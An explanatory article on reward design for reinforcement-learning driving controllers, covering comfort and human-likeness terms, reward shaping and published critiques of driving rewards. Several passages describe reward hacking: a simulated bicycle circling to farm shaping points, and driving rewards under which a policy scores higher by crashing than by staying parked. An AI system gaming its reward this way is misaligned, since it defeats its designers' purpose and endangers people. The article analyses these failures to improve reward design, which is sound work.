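# Reward design for autonomous driving: human-likeness, comfort and the side effects of shaped rewards

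## What a driving reward is, and how comfort and human-likeness enter it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for what it did, and changes its behaviour to score higher. Engineers use this method to train automated cars, mostly in simulation, where crashes injure no one. They write the scoring rule, and the program learns how to drive from the scores it receives.

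Most scoring rules for driving cover more than arrival and collisions. Designers add terms for a smooth ride because passengers dislike jolts, and terms for resemblance to recorded human driving because other road users expect cars to move as they do under human drivers. These terms can have side effects, since a car may learn to earn points for smoothness or resemblance in ways that make its driving worse. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for behaviour that earns a high score but defeats the designer's purpose.

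### One braking decision

A car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) near the end of its trip has to stop behind a parked van 60 metres ahead. If it brakes at once, a steady deceleration of about 1.9 metres per second squared stops it in 8 seconds. If it carries on for 2 seconds first, only 30 metres remain and it needs twice the deceleration, 3.75 metres per second squared, but it stops after 6 seconds in total. Braking late saves 2 seconds but makes the stop harder on the passenger.

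The policy is the rule that turns what the car observes (its speed, the gap to the van) into an action (brake, coast, accelerate). It is usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. The simulator advances in short steps, say a tenth of a second, and after each one it computes the reward, a single number. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole drive, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

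Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return becomes

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

If the car never brakes, it hits the van after 4 seconds, or 40 steps. At the moment of decision, the collision penalty counts for 67% of its full value with γ = 0.99, but only 1.5% with γ = 0.9, so the van then barely affects the decision. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) treats a drive as a task that needs no discount, because it has a definite end. Nearly all the driving papers it reviews use a discount anyway, because discounting helps neural networks learn.

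Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO repeatedly runs the current policy for a batch of drives and adjusts the network on that batch. For every action in the batch, it estimates an advantage, which is how much better the return was after that action than the policy usually gets from the same state. A learned value function predicts this usual return. If drives in which the car braked immediately turned out better than predicted, PPO makes immediate braking more probable.

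It does so in limited steps. Let ρ be an action's new probability divided by its old one, and A its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

where "clip" holds ρ between the two bounds. Suppose that ε is 0.2 and that the old policy braked at once with probability 0.30. Once the new probability reaches 0.36, the formula offers no further gain, however well the drives went. On seven simulated robot tasks Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without it, on a scale where a random policy scores 0.

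### Acceleration, jerk and the comfort term

Acceleration and jerk show how much harder the late stop is on the passenger. Acceleration, in metres per second squared, measures how fast the car's velocity changes. Jerk, in metres per second cubed, measures how fast the acceleration changes, and a passenger feels it as a jolt. Both have a longitudinal part, along the direction of travel, which comes from the accelerator and the brake. They also have a lateral part, across the direction of travel, which comes from steering. A car that takes a bend with a radius of 75 metres at 15 metres per second has a lateral acceleration (speed squared divided by radius) of 3 metres per second squared. If that builds up within one second, the lateral jerk is also 3. The stop behind the van is purely longitudinal. If the brakes take half a second to reach full effect, the jerk is 3.75 for the early stop and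 7.5 for the late one.

Designers turn these quantities into penalties in different ways. The reward in *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (2026) subtracts the absolute changes in acceleration and steering angle from one step to the next. In its comfort mode, *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) subtracts the square of the jerk. At the onset of braking, the absolute penalty is twice as large for the late stop as for the early one, and the squared penalty is four times as large. Summed over the steps, the absolute penalty equals the total change in deceleration, so it is the same whether the brakes come on over half a second or two seconds, whereas the squared penalty is a quarter as large for the slower onset.

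No accepted standard specifies what a reward should penalise as uncomfortable. The prevailing industry standard for ride comfort concerns vibration in the passenger's spine and depends on exposure time, age and height. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, consider it impractical for a reward and list nine publications whose rewards leave comfort out. Two others penalise hard braking, which may conflict with safety because hard braking would be the right response if a van suddenly reversed towards the car.

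### The weighted sum

PPO works from one number per time step, so designers have to fold everything they care about into it. Abouelazm and colleagues sort the terms of published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. With human-likeness as a further term, the usual weighted sum is

r = w₁ · progress + w₂ · collision + w₃ · rules + w₄ · comfort + w₅ · human-likeness,

where collisions, broken rules and discomfort count as negative numbers.

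The weight on discomfort sets how much extra driving time is worth accepting for a smoother ride. Suppose the reward subtracts one point for each second of driving and w points for each unit of discomfort, measured as squared jerk times its duration. The onset of braking produces about 7 units for the early stop and 28 for the late one. With w = 0.05, the early stop returns −8.35 and the late stop −7.41, so PPO will favour late braking. With w = 0.2, the returns are −9.41 and −11.63, so PPO will favour early braking. The preference switches at about w = 0.095, with the same van, road and passenger.

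The effect of a weight depends on the size and frequency of the term it multiplies. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), the fuller of two reward functions has a coefficient of 3.0 for collisions, 0.05 for comfort and 0.0038 for keeping to the lane centre. But discomfort can recur at every step, whereas a collision is a single event, so a comfort term that stayed at one full unit would add up to the same penalty as a collision after sixty steps. Designers can limit this by scaling the terms first. The reward in *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* (2026) normalises jerk to a range from 0 to 1 and sets a fixed penalty of 50 for any collision. Even so, Abouelazm and colleagues find no intuitive guidelines for tuning weights by hand, and the best values may differ between manoeuvres.

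Some designers multiply reward terms instead of adding them. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) multiplies progress along the route by quality factors for lane position, speed, time to collision and comfort, among others. The comfort factor never falls below 0.5, so a rough ride can halve the reward for progress but cannot make it negative. In a weighted sum, the penalty for discomfort can outweigh the reward for progress, and a car may then do best by standing still. However, the product penalises discomfort only weakly at low speed. A jolt in the last metre before the van reduces the reward only slightly, because there is hardly any progress left to multiply.

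### Three routes for human data

Jerk can be computed from a formula, but measuring human-likeness requires data on human driving. The most direct method is to reward the car for staying close to a log, a recording of real traffic that includes each road user's path. *DriveMLP* (2026) compares the car's position and speed at every step with those of the recorded driver and maps the distance to a score between 0 and 1. If the recorded driver braked for the van at once, a policy that waits two seconds is then 3.75 metres too far forward and 3.75 metres per second too fast, and it loses points for both. The comparison makes sense only near the log, because the other recorded road users cannot react to a car that does something new. *DriveMLP* therefore ends the drive when the car strays too far from the log.

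A log records only one drive, and another competent driver might have braked a second later. Designers can instead fit a model to many recordings and reward actions to which the model assigns a high probability. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to gentle braking and 0.05 to carrying on at full speed. If the reward is the natural logarithm of the probability, gentle braking earns −0.5 and carrying on earns −3.0. Any way of stopping that is common in the recordings then scores reasonably well.

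The human model can also be used outside the reward, through a separate term in the training objective that penalizes the policy for drifting away from the model. *SimWAM* (2026) starts with a policy trained to imitate logs and keeps a frozen copy of it. It then refines the policy with reinforcement learning, while an anchor term pulls the policy's output towards the copy's output in the same state. This term has a weight of 0.2 along the direction of travel and 1 on the other coordinates, which leaves the policy freer to change when it brakes than where it steers. Other methods often measure drift with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

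Rewarding likely actions and anchoring the policy to the human model differ in how they account for future actions. A likelihood reward counts towards the return, so the policy can gain by taking one unlikely action that leads to many likely ones. An anchor like the one in *SimWAM* compares the policy with the human model in each state separately, so later likely actions don't make up for an unlikely one.

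### True reward and shaped reward

Knox and colleagues distinguish true rewards from shaped ones, and the distinction applies to all these terms. A true reward measures only outcomes the designer cares about, such as arrival, time, damage and the passenger's experience. A shaped reward adds hints about how to drive, such as keeping to the lane centre or not changing lanes. Designers are tempted to add hints because outcomes come late, and an untrained policy may crash many times before it first reaches a destination. Knox and colleagues judged that most of the published driving rewards they reviewed were shaped.

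The difference between goals and hints matters when reward terms conflict. Safety and fuel use both matter in themselves, so burning more fuel to avoid a crash is a good trade if the weights are right. Staying in the lane centre is only a hint about how to drive well, so a policy that does this and passes a cyclist too closely gains reward while driving worse.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on that paper, shows how an added reward can change it, using the example of a bicycle on a short track. The bicycle loses 1 point for each step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If it also gets 3 points for every step in the right direction, a step forward earns 2 points overall and a step back loses 1. It can then gain a point every time it goes forward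 and back, so it does better by never reaching the goal. Klassen quotes a similar result from a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, whose simulated bicycle was rewarded for riding towards the goal but not penalised for riding away, and rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

The remedy is to charge for the way back. The designer gives every state s a number φ(s), its potential, and adds to the reward for a move from s to the next state s′ the term

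F = γφ(s′) − φ(s).

Over a drive through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted sum of these terms is

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + [γ²φ(s₂) − γφ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀφ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹φ(s_T₋₁)].

The terms γφ(s₁), γ²φ(s₂) and so on each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave γᵀφ(s_T) − φ(s₀). If the potential is zero wherever a drive ends, only −φ(s₀) is left, which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies doesn't change.

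In the van example, suppose the potential is minus the deceleration the car needs to stop in time, with no discounting. At 60 metres it is −1.9. If the car brakes at once, the required deceleration stays at 1.9 until the car is at rest, when the potential rises to zero and the car gains 1.9. If the car waits, it loses 1.9 as the potential falls to −3.75, then gains 3.75 by stopping. The total is 1.9 in both cases, so the car gets an early warning for waiting but no lasting penalty.

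An ordinary jerk penalty does not cancel out in this way. A car that brakes and then releases the brake returns to its old acceleration but is penalised for both changes. The lane-centre penalty in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) likewise applies at every step according to the car's distance from the centre, so a wide berth around an obstacle is penalised more than a narrow one, and returning to the centre does not undo the penalty. A bonus for being near the centre would instead favour slow driving, because a slow car would collect it for more steps than a fast one. Terms of this kind can change which policy is best, but need not always do so. As Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, the 1999 theorem shows only that no form other than potential-based shaping is guaranteed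 to preserve the best policy in every possible environment.

Even shaping with a potential does not guarantee that PPO learns well. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained PPO agents with a limited view to cross small grids, some with a row of lava in the way. On the lava grid, a potential based on the shortest walkable path sped up learning. One based on straight-line distance had no detectable benefit and more than doubled deaths in the lava early in training, because the potential must be zero where an episode ends. Halfway to the goal, stepping into the lava raises the straight-line potential from about −0.5 to zero, which gives a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gives about 0.12. These rewards cancel out over the episode, but PPO learns from single steps and short stretches. In 20 further runs with a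 bonus that rewarded approaching the goal but never penalised retreating, no agent learned the task.

These are toy grids, but the potential for the van has the same defect. On impact, the potential would jump from a large negative number to zero, giving the car a bonus for crashing. That bonus can mislead training until the value function has learned to offset it.

Comfort does not fit neatly into either the true reward or shaping, because a smooth ride can be part of what the designer wants. Knox and colleagues count passenger experience among the attributes of a true driving reward, and warn that a policy trained without it may show high acceleration and jerk. A potential gave the gentle and the hard stop the same total, so a designer who prefers the gentle one needs a term that changes the ranking, such as a jerk penalty. The penalty is part of the true reward if it represents what passengers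 mind, and shaping if the designer added it only to steady the controls during training. Jerk is also an incomplete measure of comfort. Knox and colleagues describe the fear passengers feel when a driver brakes later than they would like, even though the driver had seen the hazard all along. A late stop that begins smoothly could cause this fear and still score well on jerk.

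## Car-following controllers that penalise jerk and copy human spacing

A car-following controller does not steer or plan a route. Its policy observes the car's speed, the gap to the car in front, and the difference between the two cars' speeds, then chooses an acceleration. Comfort and human-likeness terms are easiest to examine in these controllers because few other reward terms interfere with them.

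### From one driver's speed to the typical gap

Zhu, Wang and Wang (2019), in *Human-Like Autonomous Car-Following Model with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller purely to imitate. They took 2,000 stretches of car following, 827 minutes in all, from instrumented cars in Shanghai, and fitted a separate policy to each of 20 drivers. In the simulation the car ahead repeats its recorded motion. The reward compares the policy's speed v with the speed v_obs that the human driver had at the same moment:

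r = −log( |v − v_obs| / v_obs ).

The paper prints this formula without the minus sign, which would reward the largest errors. The best version reproduced speeds to within 5% and gaps to within 18% on drives it had not trained on. How well a policy worked for other drivers depended on their driving style. Aggressive drivers kept an average time gap of 1.73 seconds and conservative drivers 2.28 seconds. When policies fitted to conservative drivers were tested on others, their gap errors were 23% for conservative drivers and 27% for aggressive ones.

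A policy trained in this way takes over whatever its driver did, including the mistakes. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning*, object that people may not drive optimally and that passengers may not want a car that drives like them. Their second controller therefore takes only the typical spacing from human data and adds terms for safety and comfort, all with a weight of 1:

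r = F_TTC + F_headway − F_jerk.

The safety term, F_TTC, uses the time to collision (TTC), which is the gap divided by the closing speed. It equals log(TTC/7) when TTC is below 7 seconds, and zero otherwise. It is −0.69 at 3.5 seconds and falls without limit as TTC approaches zero. About 10% of the recorded TTC values were below 7 seconds.

The human-likeness term uses the time headway h, the time between the leader and the follower passing the same point. Zhu and colleagues fitted a lognormal distribution to the recorded headways and used its density as the reward:

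F_headway = 1 / (hσ√(2π)) · exp( −(ln h − μ)² / (2σ²) ), with μ = 0.4226 and σ = 0.4365.

This curve peaks at about 0.65 for a headway of 1.3 seconds and falls off on both sides.

The comfort term is F_jerk = j²/3600. The controller can accelerate or brake at no more than 3 metres per second squared and acts every 0.1 seconds, so the largest possible jerk is 6/0.1 = 60 metres per second cubed. Dividing j² by 60² keeps the term between 0 and 1.

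The recordings come from NGSIM, a US government project that filmed traffic on Interstate 80 near San Francisco. Zhu and colleagues extracted 1,341 car-following events, trained on 938 of them and tested on the rest. After about 20 passes through the training data, the average reward settled at 0.64 per step, just under the maximum of the headway term. The policy had learned to hold the headway that earned the most reward and keep the two penalties close to zero.

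The controller also compared well with the human drivers. Its time to collision fell below 5 seconds in about 8% of its drives, compared with nearly 35% of theirs. Its headways stayed between 1 and 2 seconds, while theirs ranged from 0 to 6. Its jerk stayed within ±5 metres per second cubed, compared with ±10 in the recordings of human driving.

It is hard to tell how much of this smoothness came from the jerk term. A jerk of 5 lowers the reward by 25/3600, or 0.007 points, about 1% of the reward for the best headway, and the study has no version without the term for comparison. The human figures are uncertain too. Kumar, Mishra and colleagues (2025) warn in *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* that jerk computed from filmed positions is partly measurement noise. With ten positions per second, an error of one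 centimetre in a single position can appear as a jerk of 30. Zhu and colleagues used a cleaned version of the NGSIM data, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

### How later controllers scale discomfort

Kumar and colleagues built a controller for roads with traffic lights. They trained it on 95 recorded leader cars from a junction in Athens and 200 simulated ones, and gave acceleration and jerk separate penalties:

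F_acc = −( |a| / a_limit )^(1/2), F_jerk = −( |j| / 150 )^(1/4).

Braking is limited to 4 metres per second squared and acceleration to 2, so that the policy responds more strongly to a shrinking gap than to a growing one, as human drivers do. The largest possible jerk is again 150, here with steps of 0.04 seconds. The weights are 0.3 for acceleration and 2 for jerk.

Both this reward and the one from 2019 normalise jerk by its maximum, but their exponents have almost opposite effects. Kumar and colleagues use 1.5 metres per second cubed as the limit of comfort. A jerk of that size is 1% of their maximum, but it lowers the reward by 0.63 points, nearly a third of the penalty for the maximum jerk. A squared penalty for the same jerk would be one ten-thousandth of its maximum.

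Braking that builds up more slowly lowers a squared jerk penalty, leaves a linear one unchanged and raises a fourth-root one. If a car reaches the same deceleration in n equal increments instead of one, a penalty with exponent p changes by a factor of n^(1−p), so ten increments multiply the fourth-root penalty by 5.6. Training with the fourth root therefore favours rare, abrupt changes in acceleration. The square-root penalty on acceleration similarly favours harder braking over a whole stop. From 15 m/s, the penalty totals about 28 points when braking at 4 m/s² and about 40 at 2 m/s², because the gentler stop takes twice as long.

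Even so, Kumar and colleagues report a smooth ride. Jerk averaged 0.63 metres per second cubed with their better policy and 3.25 with a second policy, trained with a different algorithm. They also report that jerk stayed below 1.5 for only 9.5% of the time with the better policy, against 32% for human drivers. These percentages are probably for the time above 1.5, since a car that exceeded 1.5 for nine-tenths of the time could not average 0.63. A root penalty can produce a low average by discouraging any use of the pedals. When the light turned green, both policies pulled away at the maximum acceleration.

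Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, score comfort by averaging acceleration, steering rate and jerk, each divided by its maximum. They print the formula without absolute values, so taken literally it would reward braking as if it were comfortable. Comfort has the lowest priority in their reward, with a weight of 1/16, while a collision subtracts between 25 and 50 points depending on speed. A car would have to drive with maximum discomfort for 400 steps to lose as many points as in the mildest collision.

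Two controllers from 2026 penalise jerk without normalising it. The comfort mode of *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* subtracts the square of jerk from the reward. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic*, on cars that join a convoy, subtracts the absolute value of jerk only when it exceeds 4 metres per second cubed, and its collision penalty is 10,000.

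| Controller | Jerk penalty per step | Cost of ten equal increments, compared with one jolt |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | j²/3600 | one tenth |
| *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, comfort mode | j² | one tenth |
| Abouelazm and colleagues | share of maximum jerk, divided by 48 | the same |
| *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* | absolute jerk if above 4, otherwise 0 | the same, or nothing if each increment stays below the threshold |
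| Kumar and colleagues | 2 · (share of maximum jerk)^(1/4) | 5.6 times as much |

### Braking from 20 metres per second

Increasing the braking force gradually reduces jerk but lengthens the stopping distance in an emergency. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) has to brake at 6 metres per second squared. It can reach this deceleration in a single step of 0.1 seconds, with a jerk of 60 metres per second cubed, or in ten equal steps over one second, with a jerk of 6 in each. The gradual onset cuts the sum of squared jerk from 3,600 to 360 but increases the stopping distance from about 33 metres to 42.

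If the obstacle stands 45 metres away, the car stops in time either way, and whether it brakes abruptly or gradually depends on the weights. The time-to-collision term of Zhu and colleagues penalises the abrupt stop by about 33 points in total and the gradual one by about 59, because the gradual stop brings the car closer to the obstacle at higher speed. Before weighting, their jerk term adds a penalty of 1 for the abrupt onset and 0.1 for the gradual one. With a weight of 1 on jerk the totals are −34 and −59, so the policy will brake abruptly. With a weight of 50 they are −83 and −64, so it will brake gradually. The switch happens at a weight of about 29. Without the jerk term's division by 3,600, it would happen at about 0.008, and even with a weight of 1 the gradual stop would score more than 3,000 points higher.

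If the obstacle is only 35 metres away, the gradual onset ends in a collision at about 9 metres per second. Suppose the reward consists of the jerk term and a penalty of 50 for a collision. With normalised jerk, the total penalty is 1 for the abrupt stop and 50.1 for the collision, so the policy will brake hard. With plain squares, the totals are 3,600 and 410, so the policy will earn a higher reward by crashing. The collision penalty would have to exceed 3,240 to prevent this.

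*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* uses both plain squared jerk and a penalty of 50, but avoids the problem because its controller acts once per second and keeps acceleration within ±3. Jerk therefore never exceeds 6, and the jerk penalty never exceeds 36 per step. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the same formula would give a penalty a hundred times as large for the same change in acceleration.

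A policy can also use more than one increment but fewer than ten. With two, the car stops after 34.3 metres, still short of the obstacle at 35, and the squared jerk is half that of the abrupt onset. A reward that penalises only jerk and collisions favours this choice, even though it reduces the safety margin by a metre, because it treats a near miss the same as a wide one. Adding a time-to-collision term penalises the loss of margin.

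Designers restore hard braking in several ways. *How to Brake?* (2025), on emergency braking between two other cars, combines a jerk penalty with a risk penalty based on time to collision with the cars ahead and behind, and adds a fixed reward for ending without a collision. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* drops the jerk term when the passenger asks the car to stop. The car then gains 2 points for each step at a standstill and loses 50 for each step in which it maintains or increases its speed. Hard braking is not penalised, so the car scores highest by stopping as quickly as possible.

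Experiments by Abouelazm and colleagues at simulated intersections suggest that an explicit risk term can prevent many collisions. In the densest traffic, a policy rewarded for making progress and obeying traffic rules collided in 61.9% of its drives. Adding terms for comfort, lane keeping and target speed barely changed the rate, to 62.7%, while adding a term for driving risk reduced it to 38.8%. The effect of the comfort term alone is unknown because they added it together with the other two and did not measure comfort.

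### What human headways contain

The headway term of Zhu and colleagues rewards the most common headway on one stretch of freeway. The recordings cover about 500 metres of road for 45 minutes on one afternoon in April 2005, as congestion built up. In the fitted distribution, two-thirds of headways are longer than the most common one, and about one in six is shorter than a second.

The reward conflicts with the official advice on headways that the paper quotes. German police impose fines for headways below 0.9 seconds, yet a car at this limit earns 0.49 points per step. A car at the 1.8 seconds that Germany recommends earns 0.47, and one at the 2 seconds that several US driver training programmes teach earns 0.38. The time-to-collision term does not correct this, because it is zero whenever the gap is not closing, however short the gap is.

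The controller did not reproduce human headways below one second or above two, because a policy that maximises a density moves towards its peak. Its driving is safer than the recorded traffic but also less varied, since every car with this policy aims for the same headway.

A headway of 1.3 seconds may still be too short for this controller. At 20 metres per second it leaves at most 26 metres to the car ahead. If that car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it stops in about 33 metres, which gives the controller at most 59 metres to stop. The controller cannot brake harder than 3 metres per second squared and needs 67 metres, so it would hit the car ahead even if it reacted instantly. Zhu and colleagues took this braking limit from the recordings as well, and ordinary traffic contains few emergencies. The journal version, *Safe, efficient, and comfortable velocity control based on reinforcement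 learning* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2020), adds a separate collision-avoidance strategy, partly for safety and partly to speed up training.

Human gaps also depend on the car behind, which a single curve leaves out. *The impact of the following vehicles behaviors on the car following behaviors* (2025) infers drivers' preferred speeds and gaps from recorded drives. The preferred range was wider when the car behind kept its distance than when it followed closely. A distribution fitted to all drivers therefore mixes gaps that people chose freely with gaps that they kept under pressure from behind.

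*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* applied the fitted freeway curve to a simulated city street without changing μ or σ. Neither driving mode kept the headway that the curve rewards most. The average headway was 3.0 seconds in fast mode and 6.4 seconds in comfort mode. Slow traffic explains part of this, because time headway grows without limit as a car comes to a halt. But the two modes had almost the same average speed, so the difference between them probably comes from the rewards. In comfort mode, the best headway earns 0.99 points per step, while even the smallest change of acceleration loses 1 point, so closing a gap brings little net reward.

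Kumar and colleagues avoid both the standstill problem and the dependence on recorded gaps by calculating the desired distance S* from the speed v:

S* = 2 m + v · 1.5 s.

The spacing reward is a lognormal curve scaled to peak at 1 when the gap S equals the desired distance S*. With the chosen parameters, it simplifies to exp(−½ (ln(S/S*))²). This is a gentle incentive, since a car at half the desired distance still earns 79% of the maximum. A separate, much stricter rule overrides the policy and brakes at the full 4 m/s² whenever the gap falls below a safe distance. At equal speeds this safe distance is v · 1.5 s, only 2 metres less than the desired one. When the leader braked at 6 m/s² in a test, both policies stopped about 2 metres behind it, but because of the override rule, the test is weak evidence of what they learned from the reward.

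The trained cars kept shorter gaps than the human drivers in Athens, with a similar time to collision. *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* adapts the same reward to freeways and makes the time gap an input to the policy, so that an operator can set it. In a simulated column of 100 cars, the road carried 1,773 vehicles per hour when 60% of the cars used a gap of 1 second and the others used 1.5 or 2 seconds. It carried 1,508 when 60% used a gap of 2 seconds. A designer who sets the gap directly has to weigh capacity against safety, whereas the 2019 reward copied the spacing of drivers on Interstate 80.

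## Eight checks applied to published driving rewards

A car-following reward has few enough terms that simple arithmetic can show when a jerk penalty makes a crash score better than hard braking. Knox and colleagues did similar arithmetic for rewards that cover whole drives. They developed eight checks for driving rewards, most of which a designer can apply before training a policy.

The review covered 19 papers from 2017 to 2020, including every study of reinforcement learning for driving that the reviewers found at leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They chose ten of the papers arbitrarily for closer study and wrote to the authors for details that the papers left out.

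Five of the eight checks cover hints about how to drive, the ranking of good and bad drives, the accepted risk of a crash, loopholes, and missing outcomes. A reward that fails any of these has a fault. The other three checks cover outcomes counted twice, tuning by trial and error, and incomplete descriptions. Failing one of these three is only a warning that something may be wrong.

### Shaping, and the car that kept to the middle

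The first check is for unsafe shaping. A shaping term needs a guarantee that it leaves the best policy unchanged, which potential-based shaping provides, or at least a persuasive argument that it does no harm.

Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 rewards contained shaping. They considered two more debatable and found none in the other four. The shaped rewards penalised changing lanes, leaving the lane centre, steering anywhere but straight ahead and, in one case, having the turn signal on. The penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of the 13 papers were among the ten that Knox and colleagues studied closely, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe.

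Only one of the eight discussed an unwanted effect of its shaping. Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues (2018), in *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to drive in a rally video game, using camera images and the car's speed. They first tried a reward from earlier work that depends on the speed v and on the angle α between the car's heading and the road. It did not stop the car from sliding along the guard rail, because the rail runs parallel to the road. They therefore subtracted the distance d from the middle of the road:

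R = v(cos α − d).

In a comparison on one track, the car with the new reward hit objects 2.3 times per kilometre instead of 9.2, and its speed fell from 106.3 to 91.4 km/h. Unlike a racing driver, it did not take bends on the inside. Jaritz and colleagues attribute this partly to poor anticipation and partly to the car always trying to stay in the middle of the track. The formula rewards staying central, since at d = 0.5 a car that follows the road earns half as much per step as it would in the middle and would have to drive twice as fast to make up the difference.

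Whether the term did more good than harm depends on the goal. Losing 14% of the speed is serious in a race, but in ordinary traffic most passengers would accept it to have a quarter as many collisions. Jaritz and colleagues also tried a version that penalised distance only beyond the edge of the road, which leaves the car free to choose its line through a bend, but it reduced hits less than the other versions with a distance penalty. They suspect that a constant reward across the road gives the learning algorithm too little guidance.

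Later theory supports caution about even small hints. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a simple example in which a reward that slightly values means as ends produces a policy that performs badly on the true goal. Designers still use such hints widely. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA driving simulator, lists heading alignment and steering smoothness among common reward terms. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes newer systems whose designers still weight reward components by hand.

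### A crash halfway or a parked car

The second check compares the returns of two trajectories whose ranking people would clearly agree on. Knox and colleagues chose a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and a car that never leaves its parking space. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten rewards, since a collision appears impossible in the tenth task. Seven of the nine gave the drive that crashes a higher return than staying parked.

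The table gives undiscounted returns for five of the nine reward functions, based on the formulas and assumptions that Knox and colleagues list. In the first three, the crash has a higher return than parking.

| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a route through a town | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Reaching a destination in CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Driving through a roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
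| Turning at an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

In the first three tasks, the car earns points at almost every step but loses points for a crash only once. On the town route, it earns up to 1 point for each tenth of a second at the desired speed and loses 1 point for a crash, so a crash cancels out the reward for a tenth of a second of good driving.

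These rewards still favour arriving over crashing, because a crash ends the drive and the car loses whatever it would have earned on the rest of the route. A policy can therefore learn to avoid collisions that are easy to avoid. The small penalty matters most when the car has nothing to gain by waiting. In the roundabout task, the car loses 1 point per second and 10 points for a crash. If an obstacle blocks the road until time runs out, the car loses as many points by waiting ten seconds as by driving into it. Abouelazm and colleagues warn more generally that the penalties for a long wait can add up to more than the penalty for a collision.

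Some rewards have the opposite problem. The review of work in CARLA also lists a small bonus for every step without a collision, which the car receives even when parked.

### How many kilometres per crash

Even if a reward ranks a crash below parking, a policy may still gain by risking a crash for the chance to arrive. The third check calculates how much risk the reward accepts. Let p be the share of trips that end in arrival, and suppose that all the others end in a crash halfway. Driving and parking have the same expected return when

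G(parked) = p · G(arrival) + (1 − p) · G(crash),

where G is the return. At this indifference point there are p/(1 − p) complete trips for every crash, plus the half trip that led to the crash:

km per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length.

Suppose a 10 km trip earns 100 points, half the trip earns 50, and parking earns nothing. With a crash penalty of 20, a drive that crashes halfway still returns 30 points, which is better than parking. With a penalty of 150, it returns −100. Driving and parking then score equally at p = 0.5, and the formula gives (1 + 0.5) × 10 = 15 km per crash, so a policy that crashes every 16 km would still score better than one that leaves the car parked.

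In this example the car earns 10 points per kilometre, so the number of kilometres it must drive between crashes to offset the penalty is a tenth of the penalty. A designer who wants at most one crash per million kilometres therefore needs a penalty of 10 million points.

Knox and colleagues applied the formula to the two rewards that rank a crash below parking. In the crowd, arriving is worth 89 points more than parking and crashing is worth 2,222 points less, so about 25 arrivals make up for one crash. Trips there are only 40 metres long, so driving with one crash every 1.02 km scores the same as parking. At the intersection, where trips are about 20 metres long, the break-even rate is one crash every 0.11 km.

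For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far US drivers travel between crashes that the police record. For a drunk driver aged 16 or 17, they multiplied that age group's crash rate by 37. Under the crowd reward, the stricter of the two, the acceptable crash rate is about 2,000 times this driver's, and none of the nine rewards requires safer driving than this driver's.

The distances are rough because they depend on how long a parked car waits before the drive counts as over. Knox and colleagues assumed 120 seconds for the crowd task. With 60 seconds, the penalty for parking would halve and the distance would be 3.2 km, still far below any of the human figures. The comparison is less fair to Jaritz and colleagues, because their car drove in a racing game, where Knox and colleagues say real-world safety standards should not apply.

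An unshaped reward can also fail this check. Suppose designers use self-play, in which copies of one policy drive all the cars, and give +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a crash. Parking earns 0, so the crash ranks last, as it should. But p is again 0.5, which means that driving with a crash every 1.5 trip lengths scores the same as parking. With a penalty of 100, the break-even rate would be one crash every 100.5 trip lengths.

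Knox and colleagues suggest expressing all outcomes in money, which would also give designers a basis for choosing the crash penalty. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued small reductions in the risk of death at $11.6 million per statistical life. If the passenger would pay $20 for the 10 km trip, one point is worth 20 cents, and a penalty of 10 million points is worth $2 million. That is about a sixth of the value of a statistical life, so the penalty is less extreme than it looks. Under the +1 and −1 reward, by contrast, a crash costs the same as a single fare.

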